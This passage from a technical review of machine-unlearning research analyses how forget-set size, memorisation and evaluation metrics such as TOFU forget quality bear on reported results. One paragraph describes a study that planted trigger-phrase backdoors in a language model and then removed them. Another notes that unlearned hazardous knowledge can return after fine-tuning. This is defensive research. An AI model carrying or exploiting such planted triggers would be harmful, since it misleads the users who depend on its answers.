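Both trends are consistent with longer training on larger requests. The 1% request contains only 40 questions, which often gave the methods too few updates to have much effect. On Qwen3-1.7B, the smaller request was harder for these methods. Eight of the ten methods left the answer probability above 0.8 at 1%, while at 10%, NPO reduced it from 0.96 to 0.34 and RMU from 0.99 to 0.09, both with no loss of utility.

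Longer training can also make the model collapse. On Gemma-3-4B, gradient ascent left utility at 0.58 after the 5% request, about the same as before unlearning. After the 10% request, both the answer probability and the utility were zero.

The settings probably differed somewhat between forget-set sizes. Yu and colleagues mention minor adjustments to their own method for very different forget sets. On both Llama models, gradient ascent suppressed the answers less at 10% than at 5%, which would be surprising if it had run for twice as many updates with the same settings. Small differences mean little because the results give a single value for each combination, with no range over repeated runs, and each forget set contains different authors.

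Koh and colleagues' study of token weighting, which tuned its settings for each forget-set size, also found no general rise in what the model kept. They tested eight methods on Llama-3.2-1B, measured the probability of only the words that carry the answer, and compared each result with the retrained model. The table shows the size of the difference as a percentage of the retrained model's probability. The first three methods appear above; the other five give different weights to different tokens.

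| Method | 1% forgotten | 5% forgotten | 10% forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 14.9 | 19.5 | 39.2 |
| NPO | 40.6 | 36.9 | 36.6 |
| Uncertainty weighting (their method) | 4.7 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| Named entities only | 50.9 | 38.5 | 55.8 |
| Nouns only | 44.5 | 26.6 | 29.7 |
| WGA | 22.5 | 29.9 | 1.6 |
| SatImp | 18.3 | 15.5 | 20.2 |
| TNPO | 143.3 | 34.6 | 43.1 |

WGA, SatImp and TNPO set their weights by how confident the model is in each correct token. The gap was wider at 10% than at 1% for three of the eight methods and narrower for the other five. It widened most for gradient ascent. At 1% and 5%, gradient ascent made the answers less likely than the retrained model did, but at 10% it left them more likely.

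Koh and colleagues got these results after tuning the settings for each size with a score that combines forget quality and utility. Larger requests did not consistently reduce utility more, either. With their own method, utility fell by 7.2% at 1%, 8.3% at 5% and 3.5% at 10%. They also found that small forget sets needed a stronger penalty than large ones. This would be expected if the number of updates matters, because their ten passes in batches of 16 come to about 25 updates at 1% and 250 at 10%.

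### Forgetting people in vision-language models

The clearest recent evidence that a larger unlearning request can leave more information behind comes from models that process both images and text. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) invented 60 people, each with photographs, fingerprints, documents and relationships to others. They fine-tuned six models on this data, then tried to remove either one person (1.7% of the total) or five (8.3%).

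They asked the model four kinds of question afterwards. For direct recall, the model must give a fact about a person, such as an address. For identification, it is given a record or face and must say whose it is. For linking, it must decide whether two pieces of evidence belong to the same person, and for reconstruction, it must combine several clues. The score is the percentage of responses that contain the correct answer.

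The main comparison between removing one person and removing five uses a version of MMUnlearner, a method that compares the gradients of the forget and retain sets to select which weights to change. This version changes only weights in the language part of the model. The table gives the scores for both cases as percentages.

| Model | Direct recall | Identification | Linking | Reconstruction | Direct recall of retained people |
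|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 29 → 42 | 5 → 12 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 13 | 96 → 94 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 69 → 42 | 18 → 22 | 100 → 100 | 11 → 31 | 98 → 95 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 14 → 40 | 5 → 41 | 25 → 93 | 0 → 47 | 62 → 79 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24 → 45 | 9 → 49 | 0 → 100 | 11 → 76 | 69 → 94 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26 → 14 | 9 → 20 | 25 → 78 | 11 → 33 | 67 → 64 |

Scores for forgotten people rose in 16 of the 20 comparisons, stayed at 100% in two and fell in two. Sun and colleagues conclude that tests with one person understate how much a model will keep after a larger request. They discount the linking scores for the LLaVA models because these models tend to answer "yes" even about people they have never seen.

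The largest increases are hard to interpret because utility changed too. On Qwen3-VL-2B and 4B, removing one person damaged the model's recall of everyone else more than removing five did. Unlearning was therefore more aggressive in the one-person test, which alone could explain why less knowledge of the removed person remained. LLaVA-1.5-7B gives a fairer comparison because its recall of retained people was almost the same in both tests. Its three usable scores still rose by 7 to 14 percentage points. On Qwen3-VL-8B, where recall of retained people was also similar, three scores rose and direct recall fell.

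The one-person results are also based on very few questions: 42 for direct recall, 22 for identification, 8 for linking and 9 for reconstruction. A reconstruction score of 11% means one correct answer out of nine. That person may have been unusually easy to forget.

Not all other methods followed this pattern. When MMUnlearner changed both the language and vision parts of the model, 16 of the 20 scores again rose, but 12 rose when it changed only the vision part. With gradient ascent, direct recall of forgotten people was 100% on all three Qwen models after the one-person request and fell to 95%, 87% and 92%, in order of model size, after the five-person request. Between the same two requests, it fell from 88% to 58% on Llama-3.2-11B but rose from 93% to 98% on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

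With NPO, direct recall fell on all six models, though usually by only a few points. The largest fall was on LLaVA-1.5-13B, from 93% to 68%, where recall of retained people also fell, from nearly 100% to 84%. Gradient ascent and NPO both made one pass over the forgotten data, one example at a time, so forgetting five people took about five times as many updates as forgetting one. As on TOFU, more updates usually meant more forgetting and sometimes lower utility.

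### A percentage of what?

All these percentages are shares of a small fine-tuning set, not of the pretraining data, the much larger collection of text the language model learned from first. In TOFU, 10% means 400 short answers. None of the pretraining data is in the forget set, and the retrained model has also trained on all of it.

Forgetting recent fine-tuning may be easier than removing pretraining data. TOFU's invented authors appear only in the fine-tuning data, which the model learned last, while facts in pretraining data may recur in many documents and support other knowledge. The damage in TOFU was greatest close to the forgotten material. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to remove 5% of the invented authors from Llama-2-7B, answers about the remaining invented authors got much worse, answers about real authors got somewhat worse, and answers about general facts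 hardly changed. If the forget set were drawn from all of pretraining, no knowledge would be that far from the forgotten material.

The number of updates in these experiments depends on the number of forgotten examples, not on their share of the data. Five passes over 400 answers take about 63 updates whether the full dataset has 4,000 answers or 4 million. To the extent that drift comes from the number of updates, a result for "10% of TOFU" shows the effect of forgetting 400 answers and is weak evidence about forgetting 10% of a larger dataset.

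One percent of a one-trillion-token pretraining corpus is ten billion tokens, about 3,000 times the largest forget set in MUSE. That set would make up only 0.0003% of such a corpus. Under TOFU's rules, gradient difference would make five passes over the ten billion tokens and train on a similar amount of retained text. The total is about 100 billion tokens, or a tenth of a full pass over the corpus.

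## How much of the reported effect comes from the way it is measured?

The usual TOFU score, forget quality, would fall as the request grows even if the unlearned model were equally close to the retrained one every time. The score is a p-value, and the test for a 10% request has ten times as many questions as the test for a 1% request, so the same difference between the models gives a lower score. A lower score on a larger request therefore doesn't by itself show that more of the forgotten data's influence remains, though researchers often cite TOFU scores as evidence of this.

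### How forget quality works

For each question about a forgotten author, TOFU supplies a paraphrase of the correct answer and several wrong answers. The truth ratio is the average probability the model assigns to the wrong answers, divided by the probability it assigns to the paraphrase, with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. The ratio is low when the model has learned the answer and closer to 1 when it hasn't.

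The benchmark calculates this ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained model. It then compares the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the share of each model's ratios below each possible threshold. The test's distance, D, is the largest gap between the two models' shares at any threshold. If 60% of the unlearned model's ratios are below 0.5, but only 45% of the retrained model's are, D is at least 0.15.

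Forget quality is the probability of a D at least this large if both sets of ratios were random samples from the same distribution. Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *Temper-Then-Tilt*, give the approximation

forget quality ≈ 2 · exp(−N·D²),

where N is the number of questions in the forget set. The table applies it to the three standard sizes. The last column shows the average D between two random samples from the same distribution, which is above zero because small samples differ by chance.

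| Forget fraction | Questions | Score if D = 0.15 | Largest D that scores above 0.05 | Average D by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 400 | 0.0002 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

A method with a D of 0.15 passes easily at 1% but fails badly at 10%. To score above 0.05, it must get about three times as close to the retrained model at 10% as at 1%. A high score at 1% is also weak evidence of success, because 40 questions are too few to detect a moderate difference.

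In the NPO tests by Zhang and colleagues, the score fell to about 0.001 when they removed half of the authors without changing the settings. If they scored all 2,000 questions, that score corresponds to a distance D of only about 0.06, which would pass if 10% of the authors were removed.

Small tests also give coarse scores, because D can only be a multiple of 1/40 when there are 40 questions. In *LEAF-OPD*, Pang, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods that change the weights of Qwen3-8B to remove 1% of the authors. Seven of them scored exactly 0.0541, which corresponds to a D of 0.30. The next possible D, 0.325, gives a score of 0.0286, so an increase of one step in D is enough to turn a pass into a fail.

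### Converting published scores back into distances

Solving the approximation for D gives

D ≈ √(ln(2/p) / N),

where p is the published score. Pang and colleagues report scores for Llama2-7B at 5% and 10%, and the table converts them. KL is gradient ascent with a penalty on changed predictions for retained data. IDK trains the model to answer "I don't know", and DPO trains it to prefer a refusal to the original answer. LLMU adds training on random answers, and FLAT pairs each forgotten question with a template answer. LEAF-OPD, the researchers' own method, trains the model to behave as it would if instructed to withhold the information. The table leaves out a tenth method, which the paper does not explain.

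| Method | Score, 5% | Score, 10% | D, 5% | D, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 6.6 × 10⁻¹² | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Gradient difference | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| KL | 3.1 × 10⁻¹² | 2.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| IDK | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| DPO | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| NPO | 0.33 | 0.007 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| LLMU | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.40 | 0.20 |
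| FLAT | 4.4 × 10⁻²⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| LEAF-OPD | 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The scores get worse for every method except LLMU, but the distances between the unlearned and retrained models' truth ratios shrink for every method except NPO. For gradient ascent, the score is about 260 times lower when forgetting 10% of the training data than when forgetting 5%, even though the model's truth ratios are closer to those of the retrained model.

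Gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL, LLMU and FLAT all reduced utility to zero at both forget-set sizes, so most of the table compares unusable models. The smaller distances at 10% therefore do not mean that these methods worked better.

The approximation causes only small errors here. It slightly overstates large distances, giving 0.55 for FLAT at 5% where an exact calculation gives 0.54. It is also unreliable for scores near 1, and would give an impossible probability of 2 if D were zero. For a D of 0.15 with 40 questions, it gives a score of 0.81, while the exact score is about 0.77.

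The number of questions matters more. Several of the 5% scores match an exact test on 200 questions, but gradient ascent's score at 10% does not match any exact test on 400. Pang and colleagues may have scored fewer questions or calculated the p-value differently. If they scored only 300 questions at 10%, gradient ascent's distance still falls, from 0.36 to 0.33, but the distances for gradient difference, IDK, FLAT and LEAF-OPD rise slightly instead of falling. The conversion therefore shows that the sharp drop in scores greatly exaggerates any change in distance, but it does not show that the distances fell.

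Another problem with the p-values, regardless of the number of questions, is that the test assumes independent samples. But both models answer the same questions, and 20 questions about one author are likely to be related.

### Does difficulty rise steadily with size?

In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) translated TOFU to test whether a fact forgotten in one language is also forgotten in others. They used the 10% forget set throughout because, they write, difficulty "increases monotonically with forget set size". Their evidence is English results for Llama 3 at 1%, 5% and 10%.

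The original model's reported forget quality falls from 0.001 when 1% of the data is to be forgotten to 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ at 5% and 2 × 10⁻²¹ at 10%. No unlearning method had been applied to this model, so the fall cannot come from unlearning getting harder.

The next table converts all their scores, assuming they used every question. Preference optimisation here trains the model to give alternative answers. UNLEARN, an earlier method by Lizzo and Heck, finds the directions in the model's weights most closely tied to the forget set and removes them.

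| Method | D, 1% | D, 5% | D, 10% | Utility, 1% | Utility, 5% | Utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| KL | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
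| NPO | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| FLAT | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| UNLEARN | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

No method's distance D rises at both steps, even if the 10% test used only 300 questions. FLAT's published score improves as the request grows, from 0.054 to 0.074 to 0.084. Chance alone adds much more to D with 40 questions than with 400, so the falls in D for FLAT and UNLEARN are not good evidence that larger requests are easier.

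The utility figures do not depend on the number of forget-set questions, and they support part of the claim. Five of the seven methods lost a lot of utility when the forget set grew from 1% to 5% of the training data. But preference optimisation and gradient difference both did worse at 5% than at 10%, and FLAT and UNLEARN hardly changed.

### Settings that change with the request

A researcher who compares forget sets of different sizes has to decide how long to train on each one. A fixed number of passes over the forget set, as in TOFU's rules, gives larger sets more updates. With a fixed number of updates, the model sees each example less often when the set is larger. Either choice could produce a difference between sizes that is unrelated to how hard the data are to remove.

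Tuning methods separately for each request size can produce very different settings, even though it seems fairer. Block and colleagues tuned their methods on Llama 3.1 8B for the best forget quality at 5% and at 10%. For gradient ascent, this gave a learning rate ten times lower at 10% than at 5%, which left the model almost unchanged. Utility fell from 0.64 to 0.58 after the 5% request but stayed at 0.64 after the 10% request. Judged by utility alone, the larger request would seem easier.

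Each method was run with five random seeds, so the scores can be converted into distances more carefully. T3, the method the paper proposes, leaves the language model unchanged. It flattens the model's output probabilities, then uses a small classifier to favour words that fit the retained data. ULD trains a small assistant model on the forget set and uses it to adjust the main model's predictions. IdkDPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the forgotten answer. The table gives each method's average score and the average of the distances implied by its individual runs, calculated without the approximation.

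| Method | Settings at 5% and 10% | Score, 5% | Score, 10% | D, 5% | D, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3 | Same | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.055 | 0.052 |
| SatImp | Same | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.088 | 0.078 |
| ULD | Same | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.118 | at least 0.13 |
| SimNPO | Different loss settings | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| NPO | Learning rate 10 times higher at 10% | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.064 | 0.081 |
| IdkDPO | Retain weight 30 times lower at 10% | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.082 | 0.109 |

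All six scores fell, but only three of the distances (D) from the retrained model rose. The larger test did not cause those rises, since more questions tend to reduce D. The change in settings could explain the rises for NPO and IdkDPO. ULD used the same settings at both sizes, including the number of passes, so it is the clearest case of a larger request leaving a model further from the retrained one. T3 and SatImp also kept their settings, but their distances fell slightly.

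The balance between forgotten and retained examples can also shift. Pang and colleagues repeat each forgotten example 45 times in their TOFU experiments, so a 1% request produces 1,800 forgetting examples against 3,960 retained ones, or about one for every two. With the same setting, a 10% request would produce 18,000 against 3,600, or five forgetting examples for every retained one. If utility then fell, the cause could be weaker protection for the retained data. The MUSE news test has a similar problem if the retain set stayed the same size while the forget set grew fourfold.

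### Variation between runs

Runs of the same method can differ by more than the effect of increasing the share of data to be forgotten. In tests by Block and colleagues, SimNPO scored 0.967, 0.003, 0.641, 0.700 and 0.367 in five runs with 10% of the training data to be forgotten, so a study with only one run could have reported an almost perfect result or a failure.

Repeating the unlearning does not remove all of this variation, because the result also depends on the model that the method starts from. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, trained image classifiers with 75 different random seeds and ran each stochastic method ten times on every one. If a researcher trains I models and unlearns each of them J times, the variance of the average result is

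(1/I) · (variance from training + variance from unlearning / J).

Repeating unlearning on the same trained model reduces only the variance that comes from unlearning. For UNSIR, one of the methods tested, training contributed an average of 38.6 to the variance in accuracy on the forgotten images, and unlearning contributed 22.9. The average accuracy over ten unlearning runs on one trained model therefore has a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for one run on each of ten trained models. The training seed mattered much less for some other methods. With Random Labels, for example, accuracy on the forgotten images hardly varied.

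Differences between runs are even harder to interpret when researchers vary the size of the forget set, which Lanyon and colleagues did not do. Each TOFU size has its own forgotten authors and its own retrained model for comparison, so a difference between one run at 1% and one at 10% could come from the choice of authors or the retrained model instead of the size. More training runs are practical on this benchmark, since training a one-billion-parameter Llama model on it took about ten minutes.

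### Scores tied to one answer

Forget quality can also mislead when the forget set stays the same size, because it tests only a few fixed answers to each question. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove 1% of the authors from Llama 3.1 8B. Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03 on a logarithmic scale where 0 is a perfect score. Yet in the paper's examples, the model still repeated the forgotten answers word for word. Replacing the paraphrased answers in the test with the original ones lowered the score to −31.05.

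One proposed measure, FADE, uses answers the models generate themselves. It samples 100 answers to each question from the retrained model and calculates how much more probable they are, on a logarithmic scale, under the retrained model than under the unlearned one. It then does the reverse with answers from the unlearned model and adds the two averages. FADE is zero if the models give every answer the same probability. Because it is an average and not a p-value, adding questions does not automatically make it worse.

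Cho and colleagues tested unlearning methods on requests to forget 1%, 5% and 10% of the data. At every size, no method came close to the small FADE value between two models retrained with different seeds. With gradient ascent and gradient difference, FADE rose during unlearning, so further training moved the model away from its target. They used five passes and the same learning rate at every size, so larger requests also involved more updates, and the two effects cannot be separated in their results.

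Their examples show that forget quality doesn't measure whether a model's answers make sense. When asked for the profession of one forgotten author's father, the retrained models guessed plausible jobs such as videographer or dermatologist. After a request to forget 10% of the data, the model unlearned with gradient ascent just repeated the word "narratives". Another method, inverted hinge loss, had nearly perfect forget quality, but its most likely answer was the word "the" repeated.

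### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To compare sizes fairly, researchers would have to use the same number of questions for each, for instance by repeatedly drawing 40 at random from the larger forget sets. They could also report D itself with a margin of error, as long as they allowed for the part of it due to chance. They would give every size the same amount of tuning and the same ratio of retained to forgotten examples, and report results both for equal passes and for equal updates. Testing several forget sets of each size, starting models and retrained models would show how much of a difference is noise. A measure such as FADE would detect models that pass the test by writing nonsense. None of the studies above does all of this.

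Most of the fall in forget quality disappears when the scores are converted to distances from the retrained model, but a smaller effect remains for some methods. In the results of Pang and colleagues, Block and colleagues, and Lizzo and Heck, NPO's distance rose by about 0.02 to 0.03 when the share of data to be forgotten grew from 5% to 10%. The 10% test uses more questions, which would tend to hide such a rise, so the rise is probably real, though differences in tuning may account for some of it.

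The loss of utility is better established, since it does not depend on how many forget-set questions the test uses. When the forget set grew from 5% to 10% of the training data, NPO's utility fell from 0.34 to 0.19 in tests by Pang and colleagues, and from 0.63 to 0.49 in tests by Block and colleagues. It is unclear how much of that loss comes from the larger forget set and how much from longer or more aggressive training.

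## Does the size of the request matter, or which data are in it?

Two requests of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty. Forgetting 3,000 ordinary photographs may hardly require changing the model, while forgetting 3,000 unusual ones may require a large change. This suggests another explanation for many of the results so far. Difficulty may depend on how strongly the model memorised the examples to be forgotten and how much they overlap with the retained ones, and size may matter mainly because a large request contains more of the difficult examples.

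Most of the tests below compare the unlearned model with the retrained one, so a request counts as harder if the same method leaves a wider gap between them. The gap can arise because the forgotten data still influence the unlearned model or because unlearning reduced the model's utility.

### Memorisation

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) separated content from size in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* by keeping every forget set at 3,000 images. They trained a network on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, so each forget set was 6.7% of the training data. They calculated each image's memorisation score, which is how much more likely the model is to label the image correctly if it trained on that image. One forget set contained the images with the lowest scores, another those with scores closest to 0.5, and a third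 those with the highest scores.

They rated each unlearned model by

(1 − gap on the forget set) × (1 − gap on the retain set) × (1 − gap on test images),

where each gap is the difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models. A rating of 1 means that the two models are equally accurate on all three sets.

| Method | Least memorised | Middle | Most memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
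| Further training on the retain set | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| The same, with a penalty on non-zero weights | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Influence function | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| SalUn | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Random labels | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

For the same forget fraction, the original model already scores 0.99 when the least memorised images are to be forgotten, because a model that never trained on them labels them almost as accurately as the original does. It scores 0.23 when the most memorised images are to be forgotten, which implies that the retrained model labels only about a quarter of them correctly.

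The last two methods show the opposite trend because they train the model to give wrong labels to the forgotten images. SalUn does this by changing only the weights that matter most for those images. Training on wrong labels brings the model closer to the retrained one on images that the retrained model gets wrong, but it also makes the model misclassify ordinary images that the retrained model would get right.

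Two models can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes, so Zhao and colleagues also measured how often the models' individual predictions disagreed. Disagreement rose between the least and most memorised sets for every method except random labels. It rose from 4.0% to 18.5% for the influence function, and from 6.0% to 8.0% for SalUn, even though SalUn's rating improved.

Computing exact memorisation scores requires training many models with and without each image. Zhao and colleagues found that the model's average confidence in an image's correct label over the original training run can serve as a proxy. Its rank correlation with the memorisation score was −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100, and recording it took 17% and 8% as long, respectively, as retraining the model once.

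### Entanglement

Zhao and colleagues also expected unlearning to be harder when the forgotten and retained images look alike to the model, since an update that removes one may damage the other. They measured this entanglement using the list of numbers the network computes for each image just before it chooses a label. The entanglement score is the spread of these lists within the two sets, divided by how far the centres of the two sets are from the centre of all the data, so it is high when the sets overlap.

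On CIFAR-10, every method's rating fell as entanglement rose. Between the least and most entangled forget sets, the rating fell from 0.95 to 0.91 for further training on the retain set, from 0.94 to 0.80 for gradient ascent with a retain term, and from 0.77 to 0.44 for random labels.

However, the average memorisation score also rose between these sets, from 0.08 to 0.39. The rating with no unlearning fell from 0.94 to 0.76, mainly because the retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten images fell from 95% to 77%. That drop reflects memorisation, so entanglement can explain only part of the effect.

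Accuracy on the retained images is a more direct test, because entanglement should make unlearning damage them. There was little sign of this on CIFAR-10. After further training, retain accuracy was 99.7% at low entanglement and 98.4% at high entanglement, while SalUn's rose from 91.4% to almost 100%. SalUn's rating was low for the most entangled images mostly because it forgot too much, leaving 41% of them correctly labelled compared with 77% after retraining. On CIFAR-100, further training did more damage as entanglement rose, with retain accuracy falling from 99.1% to 93.1%, but the version with a weight penalty did less damage.

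The evidence for memorisation is stronger. The most memorised of the three sets in the table above was the least entangled, so entanglement cannot explain why it was the hardest for most methods to forget.

### Random and worst-case forget sets

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, varied the size and content of the request. They removed 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of CIFAR-10, choosing the images either at random or by searching for what they call the worst-case forget set. The search gives every training image a weight, then alternates between unlearning the images with high weights and shifting weight towards images that the unlearned model still labels correctly.

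The table gives their results for retrained models, as percentages averaged over ten runs. "Judged unseen" is the share of forgotten images that a membership inference attack classifies as absent from the training data.

| Forget fraction | Error on forgotten images, random | Worst-case | Judged unseen, random | Worst-case | Test accuracy, random | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.85 | 0.00 | 12.89 | 0.00 | 93.17 | 93.45 |
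| 5% | 5.92 | 0.00 | 13.00 | 0.02 | 94.51 | 94.67 |
| 10% | 5.28 | 0.00 | 12.86 | 0.00 | 94.38 | 94.66 |
| 20% | 5.76 | 0.00 | 14.34 | 0.03 | 94.04 | 94.60 |

The retrained model's error rate on the forgotten images depends heavily on which images are removed and hardly at all on how many. With random requests, the model mislabels between 5% and 6% of the forgotten images whether 1% or 20% of the data is removed. With the chosen images it mislabels none, even when a fifth of the data is removed.

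Random requests of any size contain about the same share of images that the model can label correctly only if it trained on them, so the number of these images grows with the request. With 50,000 training images, a 5.85% error on a 1% request is about 29 images, and a 5.76% error on a 20% request is about 576. If these images account for most of the work, a larger random request takes more work in total but not more per image. The work per image would increase only if the request contained a larger share of them.

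Retraining leaves no influence from the removed images, so the zeros in the table are not failures to unlearn. The chosen images are common ones whose labels a model can infer from the rest of the data, almost the opposite of Zhao and colleagues' most memorised images. In a collection of celebrity faces labelled by hair colour, for example, the search picked many blonde women, a common combination in that dataset. The theoretical worst cases for accuracy differ from both, since they remove the most informative records.

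Fan and colleagues also tested nine approximate methods at a forget fraction of 10%, measuring each one's average gap from the retrained model over four scores. For the five methods that do not use wrong labels, the "worst-case" images were easier to unlearn than random ones. The gap fell from 2.0 percentage points on random images to 1.4 on worst-case images for further training on the retain set, and from 9.9 to 0.8 for SCRUB, which trains the model to imitate its original behaviour on retained images and depart from it on forgotten ones. For the four methods that do use wrong labels, the gap was larger on the worst-case images, rising from 1.9 to 24.5 points for SalUn.

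The attack classified 96% of the chosen images as unseen after SalUn but none of them as unseen after retraining, so an attacker could use the difference to work out which images the company had deleted. These results agree with those for the least memorised images in the first table. The comparison of all nine methods used a single forget fraction, so it does not show whether their gaps widen as the fraction grows.

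### Why memorised data can be easier to forget

Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that stronger memorisation makes forgetting easier. They study whether updates from gradient ascent with a retain term move the model away from its old optimum or let it settle back.

The answer depends on whether the losses of the two sets curve in the same directions. Suppose the model has moved slightly away from the optimum in one direction. If the average loss curves upwards at rate h_r for the retained examples and h_f for the forgotten ones, one average update multiplies the distance from the optimum by

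1 − η((1 − α)h_r − αh_f),

where η is the step size and α is the weight on forgetting. Take η = 0.1 and α = 0.3. If both sets have a curvature of 1 in that direction, each update multiplies the distance by 0.96, and after 100 updates less than 2% of it remains. If only the forgotten examples have any curvature there, each update multiplies the distance by 1.03, and after 100 updates it is about 19 times as large. Retained examples that resemble the forgotten ones therefore hold the model in place.

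Real training uses small random batches, and their noise can also push the model out of the optimum. Chang and Khanna prove that this happens if the curvature exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises with coherence, their measure of how closely the curvatures of different examples align. In simulations with 50 retained and 50 forgotten examples, the model left the optimum close to the predicted threshold. The threshold also depends on the sizes of the retained and forgotten sets, but their experiments did not vary the forget fraction.

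A model memorises an example by fitting details that few other examples share. In a model with many weights, these details point in nearly perpendicular directions, so the curvatures barely align and little keeps the weights from moving. Chang and Khanna tested this by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images, which forces the network to memorise more, and then unlearning 10% of the images. After 450 updates, the loss on the forgotten images was 2.5 with the least noise, 2.9 with a medium amount and 5.6 with the most. Repeated runs varied widely, so only the increase with the most noise is clear.

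Chang and Khanna disagree with Zhao and colleagues mainly because the two groups define success differently. Chang and Khanna count a model as having forgotten once it leaves its old optimum, without comparing it with a retrained model. By that standard a memorised photograph is easy to forget, because little prevents the loss on it from rising. Matching the retrained model on that photograph is harder, because the original model's answer may have to change completely. It is hard to make the model forget an ordinary photograph of a cat, but the retrained model would still recognise it, so little has to change. Zhao and colleagues' results fit this account, because several methods reduced accuracy substantially on the most memorised images but left it high on the least memorised.

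### When a small sample is enough

In some tests on language models, a larger forget set made no difference. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave unlearning methods only a small random part of the usual forget set. One of their benchmarks, WMDP, tests whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge of biology or computer security. The table gives their biology results, in percentages, for a model with seven billion parameters. The questions have four options, so a model that guesses is wrong 75% of the time.

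| Part of forget set used | Errors on hazardous questions, RMU | Accuracy on general questions, RMU | Errors on hazardous questions, NPO | Accuracy on general questions, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | 58.5 | 35.4 | 58.5 |
| Random 5% | 72.0 | 56.7 | 72.5 | 54.1 |
| Random 10% | 72.4 | 56.7 | 74.5 | 50.7 |
| All | 69.5 | 57.5 | 74.1 | 52.2 |

Unlearning with five percent of the texts worked about as well as unlearning with all of them, and more elaborate ways of choosing the sample gave little or no improvement. Small samples were also enough on the MUSE benchmark to stop models from reproducing much of the forgotten text.

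The smaller samples needed more passes. RMU normally makes one pass over the full forget set, but with a 1% sample it needed more than 70 to get a similar result. Seventy passes over a 1% sample process about 70% as much text as one full pass. The number of updates therefore seems to have mattered more than the variety of the texts, as in many of the tests on TOFU.

Pal and colleagues also reduced each sample to its keywords, such as the names of bacteria and drugs. Unlearning with 300 passes over the keywords alone removed most of the knowledge that unlearning with the full texts would have removed. In their examples, the model responded to biology texts with gibberish whether they had used the keywords, the 5% sample or the whole set. A small sample is enough because this kind of unlearning disrupts a whole topic, and any part of the forget set can identify that topic. They expect the effect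 to be much weaker if the examples are independent of one another.

The one disadvantage of the smaller sample was that the unlearning was sometimes easier to undo. When Pal and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on unrelated material such as school mathematics problems, some of the hazardous knowledge came back, in some tests faster and more fully after unlearning with a small sample.

More examples can even help if they all show the same behaviour. Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *RapidUn*, planted 799 bad examples in a set of about 8,000 instructions and answers. Each paired a trigger phrase with a science-fiction answer, such as a claim that people acquire Bitcoin by telepathy. The trained model gave such answers to 84% of test questions with a trigger. Their method estimates how strongly each example affects the others and weights its updates accordingly. It reduced the rate to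 24% with ten of the planted examples and to 15% with about 40. Gradient ascent with a retain term reduced it to 39% and 25%, respectively. Retraining without the planted data gave 5%.

The number of planted examples was 799 throughout, so the deletion request did not grow. The extra examples gave the method a better description of the one behaviour it had to remove. They also lowered the rate from 15% to 10% for kinds of trigger that were not in the training data.

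### Shared and separate targets

A request to delete personal records usually has no common target of this kind. Forgetting one customer's address does not help a model forget another's, unless it stops giving out addresses altogether. A model retrained without the deleted records would still give out the addresses of the customers who remain.

The method that Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, developed for language models has a formula simple enough to show the difference. It calculates a single change, P, to the weights of a layer by minimising

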